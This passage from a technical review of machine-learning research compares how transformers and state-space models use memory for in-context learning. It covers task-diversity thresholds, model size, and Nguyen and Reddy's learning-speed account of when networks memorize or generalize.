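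Ordinary attention solves this task with a width proportional to log R, because its softmax function can put nearly all the weight on the best match. The state-space models in the paper that can also solve it need a state that grows almost in proportion to R. This agrees with the copying result. But the paper also proves that linear attention, which lacks the softmax, can't pick out the right input at any fixed depth, even with unlimited width and access to the whole context. Some state-space models fail for the same reason, however large their state, when their gates are simple linear functions of the input.

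Experiments with practical versions of both architectures followed the same pattern. Arda and colleagues increased R from 8 to 128 and looked for the smallest width that closed 80% of the gap between ignoring the history and predicting optimally. This width stayed between 10 and 24 for transformers but grew rapidly for Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba.

On another task, where each output depended on an input a fixed number of steps earlier, the state-space model needed less memory than the transformer. The network could find that input by its position, without searching. A short buffer of recent inputs and a running estimate of the coefficients were enough. In an experiment with a delay of 16 steps, the smallest transformer that reached the 80% mark used 5.2 times as much memory as the smallest Mamba-2 that did. More state helps much more when the network has to find one item among many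 than when a running summary is enough.

### Keeping old information and writing new information

A fixed-size state must keep old information for a long time but also replace information that has gone out of date, and these demands conflict. *Naju* (Lim and Yoon, 2026) tested them separately on sequences of 2,048 tokens, four times the training length. The retention test required networks to recall scattered key-value pairs, and the overwriting test required them to track values that kept changing.

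| Network | Retention | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gated linear attention | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Mamba | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Naju | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The three existing networks ranked in opposite orders on retention and overwriting. If each network had the same configuration in both tests, and therefore the same state size, then ranking the networks by state size can't match both orders.

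Lim and Yoon attribute the conflict to how networks control their state. At each step, a network multiplies the old state by a retention factor and adds new content multiplied by a write factor. In some designs one gate sets both factors, so they can't add up to more than 1. Keeping half of a stored value for 2,000 steps requires a retention factor of at least 0.99965, so the write factor in these designs can be at most 0.00035. Lim and Yoon's own network, Naju, has a separate gate for each factor. With states of equal size, it recalled several key-value pairs better than both versions of Mamba.

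This can't be the full explanation, because xLSTM also has separate gates and was still weak at overwriting. But gating still helps explain why two networks with the same amount of state can hold very different amounts of useful information after a long input.

An update rule can also destroy a network's existing capacity. *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that erases old content from a matrix state before writing new content. The rule reads the old content along one direction and removes it along a slightly different one. This mismatch can make parts of the state grow at each step, even if the network writes nothing new. Three of eight pretraining runs on sequences of about 64,000 tokens broke down, as did four of eight runs that adapted existing models.

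The damage began before the breakdown. In one run that Zhang and colleagues replayed, the state's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in use, fell to about one. The state had as many numbers as before, but nearly all of its content lay along a single direction. A 128 × 128 matrix has 16,384 numbers, but if its rank is one, 255 numbers are enough to describe it. There was little sign of this in the training loss. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that reading and removal used the same direction, and changed how the network writes. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, the new version scored 6.8 points higher on a retrieval benchmark with 128,000-token inputs.

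### Agents with a fixed memory

The experiments so far used labels, strings and key-value pairs. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in agents that learn a new environment by acting in it, while their weights stay fixed. In one environment, an agent repeatedly searches a dark 8 × 8 room for a hidden key and then a door. If it remembers where they are, it can finish later attempts much faster.

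The researchers compared five kinds of memory. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM, compresses everything into one small vector. A full-history transformer keeps every step, while a sliding-window transformer keeps only the last 40. Memo, an earlier design, condenses each stretch of about 32 steps into four summary vectors and keeps them all. The researchers' own design keeps up to 32 recent steps and a short summary of everything earlier, which it rewrites at regular intervals. They trained all five on tasks of 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000.

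| Memory | Largest state per agent | Doors opened in a 500-step task | Doors opened in the last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 |
| Sliding window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Recent steps and summary | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 |
| Accumulated summaries (Memo) | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 |

The full history takes up nearly 8,000 times as much memory as the GRU's vector, yet the agent that used it opened fewer doors in the long runs. The sliding window had almost the same state size as the summary design and did far worse. In the long runs, both of these transformers encountered positions they had never seen in training, so their decline probably has more to do with how they handle unfamiliar lengths than with memory. But the sliding window was already behind at 500 steps, where it had seen all the positions in training.

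A larger summary brought no consistent improvement either. Wang and colleagues tried summaries of one, four, eight and sixteen vectors, and each version opened between 45 and 46 doors in the last 500 steps. That isn't surprising, since the positions of a key and a door among 64 squares take only about 12 bits. The agent did need some memory of earlier attempts, because it opened only two doors in a 500-step task without any summary, but beyond that, keeping the right information mattered more than the size of the summary.

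The full-history transformer did have a small advantage when details mattered. In a card-counting task, the agents answered questions that depended on cards dealt some time earlier. The full-history transformer was right 99.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the summary design and 93.7% for the GRU.

### Being able to learn in context and settling on it

A model whose state is too small cannot learn some tasks from context. A large enough state makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the scrambled-digit experiments, repeated runs near 6,000 tasks produced some networks that memorized and others that generalized, even though all had the same state size.

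Arda and colleagues tested the difference between ability and preference more directly. They trained one-layer transformers and Mamba-2 networks to estimate a hidden quantity from noisy observations. The best estimate weights all past observations equally in one version of the task and gives older observations less and less weight in the other. In both versions, transformers tended to learn equal weights, while Mamba-2 networks tended to learn decaying ones. Mamba-2's regret was 1.9 times the transformer's on the equal-weight version, and the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's on the other.

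The researchers then repeated the training with different starting weights, chosen to push each network toward the solution it normally missed. This closed most of the gap on both tasks. The architectures had not changed, so each network could already represent the better solution but usually failed to find it from random starting weights.

In the comparison of architectures by Kirsch and colleagues, the published settings for the recurrent networks specify 2²⁵ training tasks (about 34 million), far more than networks of this size could memorize. The comparison therefore measures how well a network learns from context when it can hardly memorize its training tasks. It doesn't show whether a network with more state would switch from memorizing to generalizing at a smaller number of tasks.

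When there are few training tasks, a network can either memorize them or learn from context. The memorizing predictor has the lowest expected training loss, however much of the context the network can hold.

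## How model size changes the number of tasks needed for generalization

If a transformer generalizes because its storage is limited, doubling its parameters should double the task-diversity threshold K\*. Testing this requires experiments that vary both network size and the number of training tasks. The few that exist suggest that the threshold rises with size up to a point, and that some networks are too small to generalize well.

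### Measuring the threshold in linear regression

The most detailed measurements come from the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues. The hidden vectors come from a normal distribution, and each sequence has 16 examples. A vector w gives the output for an input x as

y = w · x + noise,

where the noise has a variance σ² of 0.25.

Both reference predictors estimate w from the examples so far. In dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, the weight of each training vector is proportional to

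exp(−E / 2σ²),

where E is the sum of that vector's squared errors on the examples. If one training vector has E = 4 and another has E = 6, the first gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of the second. The generalizing predictor, ridge regression, estimates

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix.

K\* is the number of tasks above which extra training data moves a network closer to ridge regression instead of further away. For the "base" network, with 8 layers and an embedding width of 128, K\* was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). The result was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or from more training steps.

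Performance on new tasks improves more gradually than this suggests. The base network began to beat dMMSE on new tasks once it was trained on more than about 64 tasks. With 2¹⁰ training tasks, it beat dMMSE on vectors halfway between two training vectors but did worse than ridge regression. With 2¹⁵, it matched ridge regression on those vectors.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network above the threshold would start to memorize if it were trained for longer. They trained a smaller network for 2 million steps instead of 500,000, and its threshold did not move. With up to 2¹⁰ training tasks, this network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. The step at which it came closest grew roughly as K^0.47, where K is the number of training tasks. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression at the end of the 2 million steps, although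 this formula predicts that it would have started moving away by then.

### What happened when the networks grew

The smaller network, with 4 layers and an embedding width of 64, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network, mainly to study regression with more coefficients, but its results include the eight-coefficient case.

| Network | Layers | Embedding width | Parameters in the layers | Measured K\* | K\* if proportional to parameters |
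|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 64 | 0.2 million | 2¹¹ to 2¹² | (starting point) |
| Base | 8 | 128 | 1.6 million | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ | about 2^14.5 |
| Larger | 12 | 256 | 9.4 million | about 2¹⁴ | about 2¹⁷ |

The parameter counts assume the usual MLP width of four times the embedding width. The last column scales up from the middle of the small network's range.

The capacity argument fits the results for the small and base networks well. The base network has eight times as many parameters, and its threshold is about eight times as high. The thresholds are only known to within a factor of two, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 16. At 16 bits per coefficient, storing the threshold number of tasks would take about 1.9 bits per parameter in both networks, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts. But this match depends on the assumed 16 bits, and at 4 bits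 per coefficient the figure would be about 0.5.

The larger network has six times as many parameters as the base network, but its threshold is no higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers trained the larger network with a learning rate of 0.0001 and most of the others with 0.001.

Raventós and colleagues also varied width and depth separately. In the small network, increasing either one raised the threshold. In the base network, a wider embedding made no visible difference, even though doubling the width at the same depth roughly quadruples the parameters and should have raised the threshold fourfold. They hypothesize that capacity still affects the threshold at the small network's size but no longer does at the base network's. They did not vary the base network's depth by itself, so the 12-layer network provides the only evidence on deeper networks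 of this kind.

### Is storage what runs out?

The experiments with more coefficients are a sharper test of the capacity argument. Using the 12-layer network throughout, the researchers raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then 32. They doubled the number of examples each time and kept the ratio of signal to noise the same. A task with twice as many coefficients takes about twice as much room, so a network limited by storage should reach its limit with half as many tasks. Instead, the threshold doubled:

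| Coefficients per task | K\* | Coefficients in all the tasks at K\* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 2¹⁴ | 131,000 |
| 16 | about 2¹⁵ | 524,000 |
| 32 | about 2¹⁶ | 2.1 million |

If this network can store about 2 million coefficients, it can't have reached its capacity at 131,000. One possible explanation is that the generalizing procedure also gets harder. Ridge regression needs 44 running totals for 8 coefficients but 560 for 32, so a network may need greater task diversity before it learns the procedure. Raventós and colleagues did not test this explanation.

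They did test another version of the capacity argument, in which a network stores every task imprecisely. They blurred dMMSE by replacing each training vector with a cloud of nearby vectors, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the base transformer did better on new tasks than this blurred memorizer, so imprecise storage alone can't explain how well it generalized.

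Limiting what a network can store seems to encourage generalization. When Raventós and colleagues increased weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small, over three orders of magnitude, the base network's threshold for generalization fell consistently. Above the threshold, however, networks with more weight decay were less accurate, with results further from ridge regression.

In *The Effect of Model Capacity on the Emergence of In-Context Learning*, Ottlik, Ri and colleagues restricted a transformer's capacity. When they restricted it enough, the network shifted from the best predictor for its training tasks to one that suited tasks outside the training distribution. They attribute the shift to the fact that the restricted network could not fully memorize the training tasks.

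This is direct evidence that reducing capacity can produce generalization, but it doesn't show that limited storage is the cause, because size also affects how fast a network learns. *Facts in Stats* (2025) compared transformers with one, four and ten layers while varying the diversity of contexts in the training data. After the same number of steps, the deeper networks were more accurate. A network with reduced capacity that hasn't memorized its tasks may therefore lack the room to store them, or may just be slower to memorize them.

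### Modular arithmetic at three depths

In regression, the smaller networks needed fewer tasks to generalize. *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the mid-sized network did better than both the smallest and the largest.

Each of their tasks is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the network has to calculate

z = ax + by mod 29,

which means the remainder after dividing by 29. There are 29², or 841, possible tasks. A sequence lists up to 32 examples of x, y and z from a single task, and the network has to predict each z without being told a or b. The researchers trained networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, all with an embedding width of 512, on some of the tasks and tested them on others. They also held back some of the (x, y) pairs, so that a network could not succeed just by remembering the answers for particular inputs.

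The six-layer network began to solve new tasks at about 256 training tasks. At the same point, its accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that it had switched to a different method. With exactly 256 tasks, all three depths behaved differently by the end of training:

- **Two layers.** The network failed to learn new tasks from context.
- **Four layers.** The network learned new tasks from context, although its loss jumped after the first example, which He and colleagues attribute to memorization.
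- **Six layers.** The network learned to solve new tasks during training but later lost much of this ability and leaned toward memorization.

With 512 training tasks, the jump in loss after the first example disappeared at all three depths, and the six-layer network kept its ability to solve new tasks.

The researchers found that the two- and four-layer networks had learned two methods. The simpler one, *ratio matching*, only works if the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. For example, if the task is a = 6, b = 6, the context might show that (2, 3) gives 1, since 12 + 18 = 30 and 30 mod 29 = 1. The input (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so its answer is twice 1, or 2. A network can find this answer without working out a or b.

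The second method, *modular regression*, combines several examples. If the context also shows that (1, 0) gives 6, then (5, 6), which is twice (2, 3) plus (1, 0), gives 2 × 1 + 6 = 8. Any two examples that are not multiples of each other are enough to solve every other input this way. Ratio matching covers far fewer cases. Apart from (0, 0), the inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, so ten random examples include one from the same group as the new input only about 29% of the time.

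The four-layer network used ratio matching when it had few examples and switched to modular regression when it had more. The two-layer network kept using ratio matching. It had learned to multiply, but was poor at the addition needed to combine examples.

He and colleagues attribute these differences to capacity. In their account, a network with too many tasks to store has to work out each task from its examples, the two-layer network has too little capacity to combine examples well, and the six-layer network has so much that it memorizes instead. But storage in bits is unlikely to be the limit. A list of 256 tasks, at 9.7 bits each, takes about 2,500 bits. Even the complete answer tables for all 256 tasks would take only about a million bits, while the two-layer network has about 6 million parameters in its layers. The researchers used strong weight decay, which may have reduced the usable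 capacity, but probably not enough to make storing 2,500 bits a problem.

Depth could also matter because modular regression takes several operations in sequence, and two layers allow fewer of them than four. Widening a two-layer network would add parameters but no more layers for these steps. The experiment varied only depth, so it can't separate the effect of more steps from that of more parameters.

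The ranking also depends on when training stops. The six-layer network could solve new tasks after training on 256 tasks if training stopped early, but it lost this ability with further training. Four layers were therefore best only for networks trained to the end. The figure of 256 is also specific to this experiment, because the researchers chose the training tasks in structured groups of four and gave every task equal space in each batch. When they sampled batches at random, the network could not learn any tasks.

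### A minimum size for generalizing

Raventós and colleagues found that a smaller network needs fewer training tasks before it generalizes. Kirsch and colleagues found that smaller transformers failed to generalize on scrambled digits even with many training tasks. Both results make sense if a network must reach some minimum size to carry out the generalizing procedure, and if, above that minimum, larger networks need more tasks to generalize because they memorize more easily.

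On this reading, a network below the minimum size won't generalize well however many tasks it is trained on, so it has no threshold. The threshold is lowest just above the minimum size and rises as networks get larger. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, it levels off at larger sizes.

There is good evidence that a model needs a minimum size to generalize. The two-layer network in modular arithmetic combined examples poorly, and Raventós and colleagues chose their 12-layer network because it could match ridge regression with 32 coefficients. Their small network had a lower threshold than the base network, so it began to approach ridge regression with fewer tasks, but its final solution was further from ridge regression and less accurate.

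*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports a linear regression experiment in which networks never saw the same task twice, so they could not have memorized the test tasks. Larger networks made smaller errors in most cases, and the improvement was clearest on prompts that differed from those in training. The larger networks must therefore have been better at learning from examples.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that if a model's loss on a mixture of tasks keeps falling as a power of its size, a larger model will learn part of the data that a smaller one misses, even if both have unlimited training data. This supports the idea that some abilities need a minimum model size, but it doesn't show that learning new tasks from context is one of them.

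The evidence that larger networks memorize more easily is also fairly good within particular experiments. It includes the rising threshold of the small regression network, the shift that Ottlik and colleagues produced by restricting capacity, and the six-layer network's return to memorizing. It is less clear whether larger networks memorize more easily because they have more capacity or because they memorize faster.

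Combining the two effects is still conjecture. Confirming it would require training networks of many sizes on a single kind of task, from sizes that fail to generalize with any number of tasks to sizes at which the threshold no longer rises with size. He et al. come closest, but they tested only three depths and compared them in detail at only a few numbers of tasks. The regression experiments start with a network that is already large enough to generalize.

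### Experiments in which depth made no difference

Some experiments found almost no effect of size. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) trained transformers on conjunctions, which are rules such as "true if the first and third inputs are both true". With the training set fixed at 4,096 examples, adding layers barely changed accuracy on new examples. If the extra layers made memorization easier, this did not noticeably hurt generalization.

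In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how similar the regression training tasks were to each other. Each task is a vector of ten coefficients with length 1, so it can be pictured as a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole and tested the network on tasks from the whole sphere. They measured the cap's size by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it.

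With caps smaller than about 120°, networks could learn new tasks inside the cap but did worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well across the whole sphere, including the parts missing from training. The transition came at about the same angle for networks with two, three and ten layers.

This shows that depth doesn't always affect how much diversity a network needs, but it provides little evidence about K\*, because the depth comparison used 2,048 training tasks throughout and the researchers varied the number of tasks only in ten-layer networks. Storage was also unlikely to be a constraint. At 16 bits per coefficient and 2 bits per parameter, storing all 2,048 tasks takes about 164,000 parameters, and even the two-layer network had about 393,000 in its layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a large network can store all the tasks and a small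 one can't.

In *Facts in Stats*, depth affected speed but not the overall effect of context diversity. With very low diversity, networks of every depth failed to recall facts in sequences unlike those in training, so greater depth did not make up for the lack of variety, at least in this task. Moderate diversity worked best for training of medium length, and high diversity worked best only after long training.

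### Two thresholds instead of one

Part of the disagreement may come from treating the threshold as a single number. In their experiments on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found evidence for two:

- Below K₁\*, the network goes on to memorize the chains without ever learning the best generalizing method.
- Between K₁\* and K₂\*, it generalizes first and memorizes later.
- Above K₂\*, they expect it to keep generalizing however long training lasts.

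They attribute K₁\* to a competition between the parts of the network that learn each solution, and K₂\* to a limit on what the network can represent. Their evidence for K₂\* comes from how long generalization lasts. The time between learning to generalize and switching to memorizing grew approximately as

1 / (K₂\* − K)².

At 90% of K₂\*, generalization would last 25 times as long as at 50%. A network near the upper threshold could therefore seem to generalize permanently only because training ended too soon. Permanent generalization above K₂\* is still a hypothesis, since no experiment can train forever.

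The analysis of individual chains also suggests that above K₂\* the network could not reliably store and retrieve any of the chains. This is surprising, because a network with slightly too many tasks might be expected to store most of them and miss only the rest. The failure across all chains would help to explain why generalization replaces memorization completely, rather than only covering the chains that did not fit.

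If there are two thresholds, model size could affect them differently. A threshold set by what the network can represent should rise as the network grows, whereas one set by competition between two processes depends on how growth changes the speed of each. Gibson and colleagues ran their main experiments on a two-layer transformer with an embedding width of 64, so those experiments don't show how either threshold changes with size.

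The threshold in the regression experiments is closer to K₂\*, because networks below it can approach ridge regression before moving away. A limit on what the network can represent should therefore affect this threshold, so it is surprising that widening the base network had no effect. Nguyen and Reddy reject the capacity argument for their own small transformer and explain its switch from memorizing to generalizing by how fast it learns each solution relative to the other. If speed also sets the threshold in regression, a wider network will need more tasks only if the extra width speeds up memorizing more than generalizing.

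## Learning speed as an alternative to limited capacity

Nguyen and Reddy found that a small transformer stopped memorizing once it had enough training items, even though it had plenty of spare room. If networks generalized because of limited storage, this one should have kept memorizing. They propose that memorizing more items takes longer, so beyond some number the network learns to use its context before it has finished memorizing.

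### A small transformer with a sharp threshold

The task is their simplified version of the image-label experiment. The items are K random vectors of 63 numbers, each with a random label of +1 or −1, and each training sequence has n = 100 item-label pairs before the query.

The transformer has one attention layer followed by an MLP with 512 units in each hidden layer. With K well below 10,000, it memorized the labels and could not label new items from context. With K well above 10,000, it labelled new items from context but did poorly on familiar items that had no copy in the context. Accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long time, then suddenly jumped to nearly 100% as ICL appeared.

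### Two parts that add their outputs

To explain these results, Nguyen and Reddy built an even simpler "minimal model". The query's own vector contains everything the network needs to recall a stored label, while the labels in the context can reach the output only through attention. The researchers therefore assume that the MLP sees only the query, that attention handles only the context, and that the network adds their two scores:

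P(label is +1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_MLP + z_attention)).

They reduce attention to two adjustable numbers. The attention strength, β, sets how strongly the query favours items that match it, and w sets how much the copied label counts in the final score. Long random vectors barely overlap, so the query matches its copy with a strength of about 1 and every other item with a strength of about 0. The copy then receives a share

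e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

of the attention. With 100 pairs, this is 1% when β = 0, 60% when β = 5 and 99.6% when β = 10. The model has learned to use its context once both β and w are large.

The minimal model is based on assumptions, not derived mathematically from the transformer. Nguyen and Reddy justify it by testing its predictions on the full one-layer transformer.

### Why memorization slows in-context learning

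The derivation starts from the loss early in training, when β and w are both close to zero:

1. Attention is spread almost evenly over the context and has hardly any effect on the output. The MLP memorizes as if attention were not there.
2. For small β and w, the average loss is approximately

   MLP's loss − (c / n) × (e^β w − c₂w² / 2).

   Here c is the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, averaged over the training items, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the MLP.
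3. Gradient descent then changes the two attention numbers at the rates

   dw/dt = (c / n) × (e^β − c₂w)

   dβ/dt = (c / n) × w e^β.
4. Both rates are proportional to c. An untrained MLP has c = 1/2. When it gives the right label a probability of 90%, c is 0.1 and the common factor is a fifth of what it was at the start. At 99%, it is a fiftieth.

Memorization slows in-context learning by removing the errors that attention would learn from. The MLP and attention share no parameters, so memorizing in the MLP does not reduce attention's capacity.

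Both rates also contain 1/n, because the copy starts with only 1/n of the attention. Learning is therefore slow at first. It speeds up as β grows, because e^β appears in both equations. This produces a long plateau followed by a sudden jump.

To find when the jump comes, Nguyen and Reddy define a running total of the MLP's remaining error:

I_K(t) = 2 × ∫ c dt, from the start of training to step t.

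While the MLP knows nothing, c is 1/2 and I_K(t) grows by one per step. As the MLP memorizes, I_K(t) grows more slowly. If w starts at zero, the c₂w term is negligible early on and the two equations give w² = 2(β − β₀), where β₀ is the initial attention strength. Substituting this into the equation for β and integrating shows that ICL appears when I_K(t) reaches

t_ICL ≈ √(2π) × n × e^(−β₀).

For n = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 251, which must be scaled by a constant factor to match real training steps. If every sequence contained new items, the MLP could never memorize any of them, so c would stay at 1/2 and t_ICL would be the training time that ICL takes.

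With a fixed set of K items, I_K(t) may level off before it reaches t_ICL. Nguyen and Reddy interpret its final value, I_K(∞), as the time the MLP needs to memorize K items. If c stayed at 1/2 for 200 units of time and then dropped straight to zero, for example, I_K(∞) would be 200. The network learns from context if

t_ICL < I_K(∞).

### Too little capacity or too little time

I_K(t) can behave in two ways, which correspond to two different reasons for generalizing.

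In a *capacity-constrained* network, I_K(t) grows without limit because the MLP never fully memorizes its training set. If c falls to 0.01 and stays there, I_K(t) then grows by 0.02 per unit of time and passes 251 within 12,550 units. The remaining errors keep training attention, so ICL eventually appears. The threshold is the smallest K that the MLP cannot memorize.

In the case Nguyen and Reddy call *differential learning kinetics*, relative speed determines whether the transformer memorizes or learns from context, and I_K(∞) is finite. The MLP has room for all K items and will memorize them unless the transformer learns from context first. K\* is the number of items at which memorizing takes as long as learning from context, so t_ICL = I_K(∞).

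I_K(t) can also grow without limit because of the data. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item of rank f is proportional to f^(−α). With α = 1, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. If α is 1 or less, the sum 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + … grows without limit, so however many common items the MLP has memorized, a large enough collection of rarer ones will make up most of the queries. With α = 1, the thousand most common items make up 52% of queries in a set of a million, but only 27% in a set of a trillion. The average error then stays above zero and I_K(t) keeps growing. With α = 2, the same thousand items make up at least 99.9% of queries however large the set is.

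Nguyen and Reddy state the Zipf condition without deriving it. The argument strictly requires an endless supply of items, because an MLP with enough capacity would eventually memorize even the rarest item in a finite set, making I_K(∞) very large but finite. Attention would still have much more time to learn, which fits the Omniglot experiments in which skewed frequencies favoured ICL. An exponent above 1 doesn't guarantee a finite I_K(∞) either, because the error could fall to zero too slowly for its total to stay finite.

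The researchers trained the MLP by itself on between 500 and 50,000 equally common items to find out which case applied to their network. Its error fell quickly enough for I_K(∞) to be finite throughout this range. The network was therefore not capacity-constrained, even with five times the threshold number of items.

### Predicting the threshold from the speed of memorization

In the same experiments, the time needed to memorize grew as a power of the number of items:

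I_K(∞) ∝ K^ν, with ν about 0.7.

Doubling the number of items therefore makes memorization take about 1.6 times as long. Setting this equal to t_ICL gives the threshold:

K\* ∝ n^(1/ν) × e^(−β₀/ν).

Under the capacity argument, K\* would be the network's capacity divided by the bits per item, so it would not depend on the context length n. The speed argument predicts that K\* grows as n^1.43, so doubling the context length should multiply K\* by about 2.7.

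Nguyen and Reddy trained the full transformer with several context lengths and measured an exponent of 1.41. This is their strongest evidence, because they had measured ν on the MLP alone and did not adjust it to fit the transformer.

The result also means a longer context can make a network more likely to memorize. In the scrambled-digit experiments, longer sequences improved accuracy because every example helped to define the task. Here only one pair in the context is useful, and each additional pair makes it harder to find.

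The researchers also tested how long ICL takes to appear. They drew new items at every step, which prevented memorization, and trained about a hundred networks at each context length n. The median time grew in proportion to n, and a small share of networks took far longer than the rest. The formula predicts this long tail because t_ICL depends exponentially on β₀. Even a network that starts at β₀ = −0.1 should take 1.22 times as long as one that starts at 0.1. The median time also grew linearly with n in a two-layer transformer.

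The same sensitivity explains why networks near K\* end up in one of two states. Each random seed gives a slightly different β₀ and therefore a different t_ICL. Because I_K(t) rises early and then flattens, a network usually reaches its t_ICL early or never. Nguyen and Reddy ran about 250 seeds near the threshold. In a histogram for 9,666 items, the networks that learned from context mostly did so early, and the others had not done so when training ended at about 450,000 steps.

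A further test changed the labels in the context without changing how much there was to store. The query copies a random item from the context, so its label is slightly more likely to be the more common one. In a context with 55 labels of +1 and 45 of −1, the query's label has a 55% chance of being +1. This advantage pushes w upward at the start of training, towards the in-context solution. If every context has exactly 50 of each label, the push disappears, and β and w may move towards a worse solution instead.

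The theory therefore predicts that ICL will fail more often with balanced labels. ICL did fail more often, and K\* rose sharply. Even with 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to use the context. Limited capacity does not explain this change in K\*, because the network was the same and each label still took one bit to store.

### Spare capacity and the effect of a larger network

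The MLP has about 0.3 million parameters, most of them in the 512 × 512 weights between its hidden layers. Storing 10,000 one-bit labels would take only about 0.03 bits per parameter. Even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest capacity estimate from other experiments, the MLP could store more than 230,000 labels. Yet the transformer learned from context when there were more than roughly 10,000 items.

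Size could still affect K\* by changing how fast the network learns. Nguyen and Reddy did not vary the size of their network, so the following is an inference from their formulas. Suppose a larger MLP memorizes any set of items twice as fast, while t_ICL and ν stay the same. I_K(∞) is then half as large for every K, and K^0.7 has to double before memorization again takes as long as ICL. K\* therefore rises by a factor of

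2^(1/0.7) ≈ 2.7.

An experimenter who saw only the higher threshold could easily mistake this for an effect of greater storage capacity. The larger network may also learn to use its context faster. If memorization and ICL both took half as long, K\* would not change. If only ICL took half as long, K\* would fall to about 37% of its former value. To predict the effect of size, researchers would have to measure how both speeds change as the network grows, and whether ν changes too.

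Nguyen and Reddy say their theory does not rule out a role for capacity in other settings, and that which constraint applies depends on the architecture. They also caution that larger models may contain many interacting parts, and that in more natural tasks the line between memorization and generalization is often unclear.

### Why in-context learning can fade

The model also offers an explanation of transience. Once the network has learned to copy labels from the context, it makes few errors, and this slows the MLP in turn. The loss is now approximately

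r × e^(−w) + λw² / 2.

The first term is the remaining prediction error. The number r starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorizes. The second term is weight decay on attention, with strength λ.

Without weight decay, w keeps growing, although more and more slowly, and ICL does not fade. With weight decay, w settles at the value for which w e^w = r/λ. As the MLP memorizes, r falls and w falls with it. For λ = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

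| Remaining error r | Weight on the copied label, w | Probability of the right label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 64% |

The copied label is as reliable as before, but the MLP now supplies the same answer, and weight decay penalizes the attention weights. ICL fades when r falls to about λ. r can take a long time to fall that far, because at w = 5.2 the factor e^(−w) makes the MLP's gradient nearly 200 times smaller.

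In the one-layer transformer, ICL was transient when Nguyen and Reddy trained for much longer and regularized attention more heavily than the MLP. More weight decay on attention made ICL fade sooner, but with too much, the network never learned to use the context properly. With very little, ICL had not faded by the end of training.

The theory also links the losses on the two tests. Shortly after ICL appears, the loss on new items with a copy in the context is about e^(−w). When a familiar item has no copy, attention settles on some other item, whose label is wrong half the time. A wrong label costs about w, so the average loss is about w/2. This gives

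IWL loss ≈ −½ × ln(ICL loss),

and in the runs that showed transience, the measured losses followed the predicted relationship closely. At w = 5.2, the IWL loss is 2.6, much worse than the 0.69 that a network would get by giving both labels a probability of 50%. A poor score on the IWL test can therefore mean that attention is overriding the MLP, even if the MLP has begun to store the labels.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it depends on separate weight decay for the two parts. In an ordinary transformer, attention's output may pass through the MLP before it affects the prediction, so stronger weight decay on the MLP could slow both memorizing and generalizing. Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that these effects are hard to separate in larger models.

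There are other explanations of transience. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model with a gate that chooses between an in-weight and an in-context predictor. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes an account in which ICL is at first more accurate for rare classes, but IWL overtakes it once the model has seen enough examples of a class. ICL then fades because it has become less accurate than IWL, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's account it can fade while both methods give the right answer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* also proposes a third explanation, in which the balance between accuracy and simplicity shifts during training.

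### A second threshold set by capacity

Nguyen and Reddy's network had far more capacity than it needed, so capacity was never a constraint. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, learning speed and capacity each appear to set a threshold in the same network. Reddy is an author of both papers.

Their two-layer transformer first learned how often each of the ten states occurred. It then began to memorize the training chains if there were fewer than about 94 of them, the first threshold, K₁\*. Above K₁\*, it instead formed an *induction head*, in which one attention layer records which state came before each position and the next layer uses this record to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The time needed to form the induction head did not depend on the number of chains, whereas memorization took longer as the number grew.

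Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a weighted average of predictions from a memorizing part and a generalizing part. Training gives more weight to whichever part currently predicts better, which weakens the gradient to the other. A small early lead can therefore determine which part develops, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

They tested this explanation by changing the speed of each part separately:

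- **Slower generalizing.** They reduced the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal value, without changing how the network computes its predictions. K₁\* roughly doubled.
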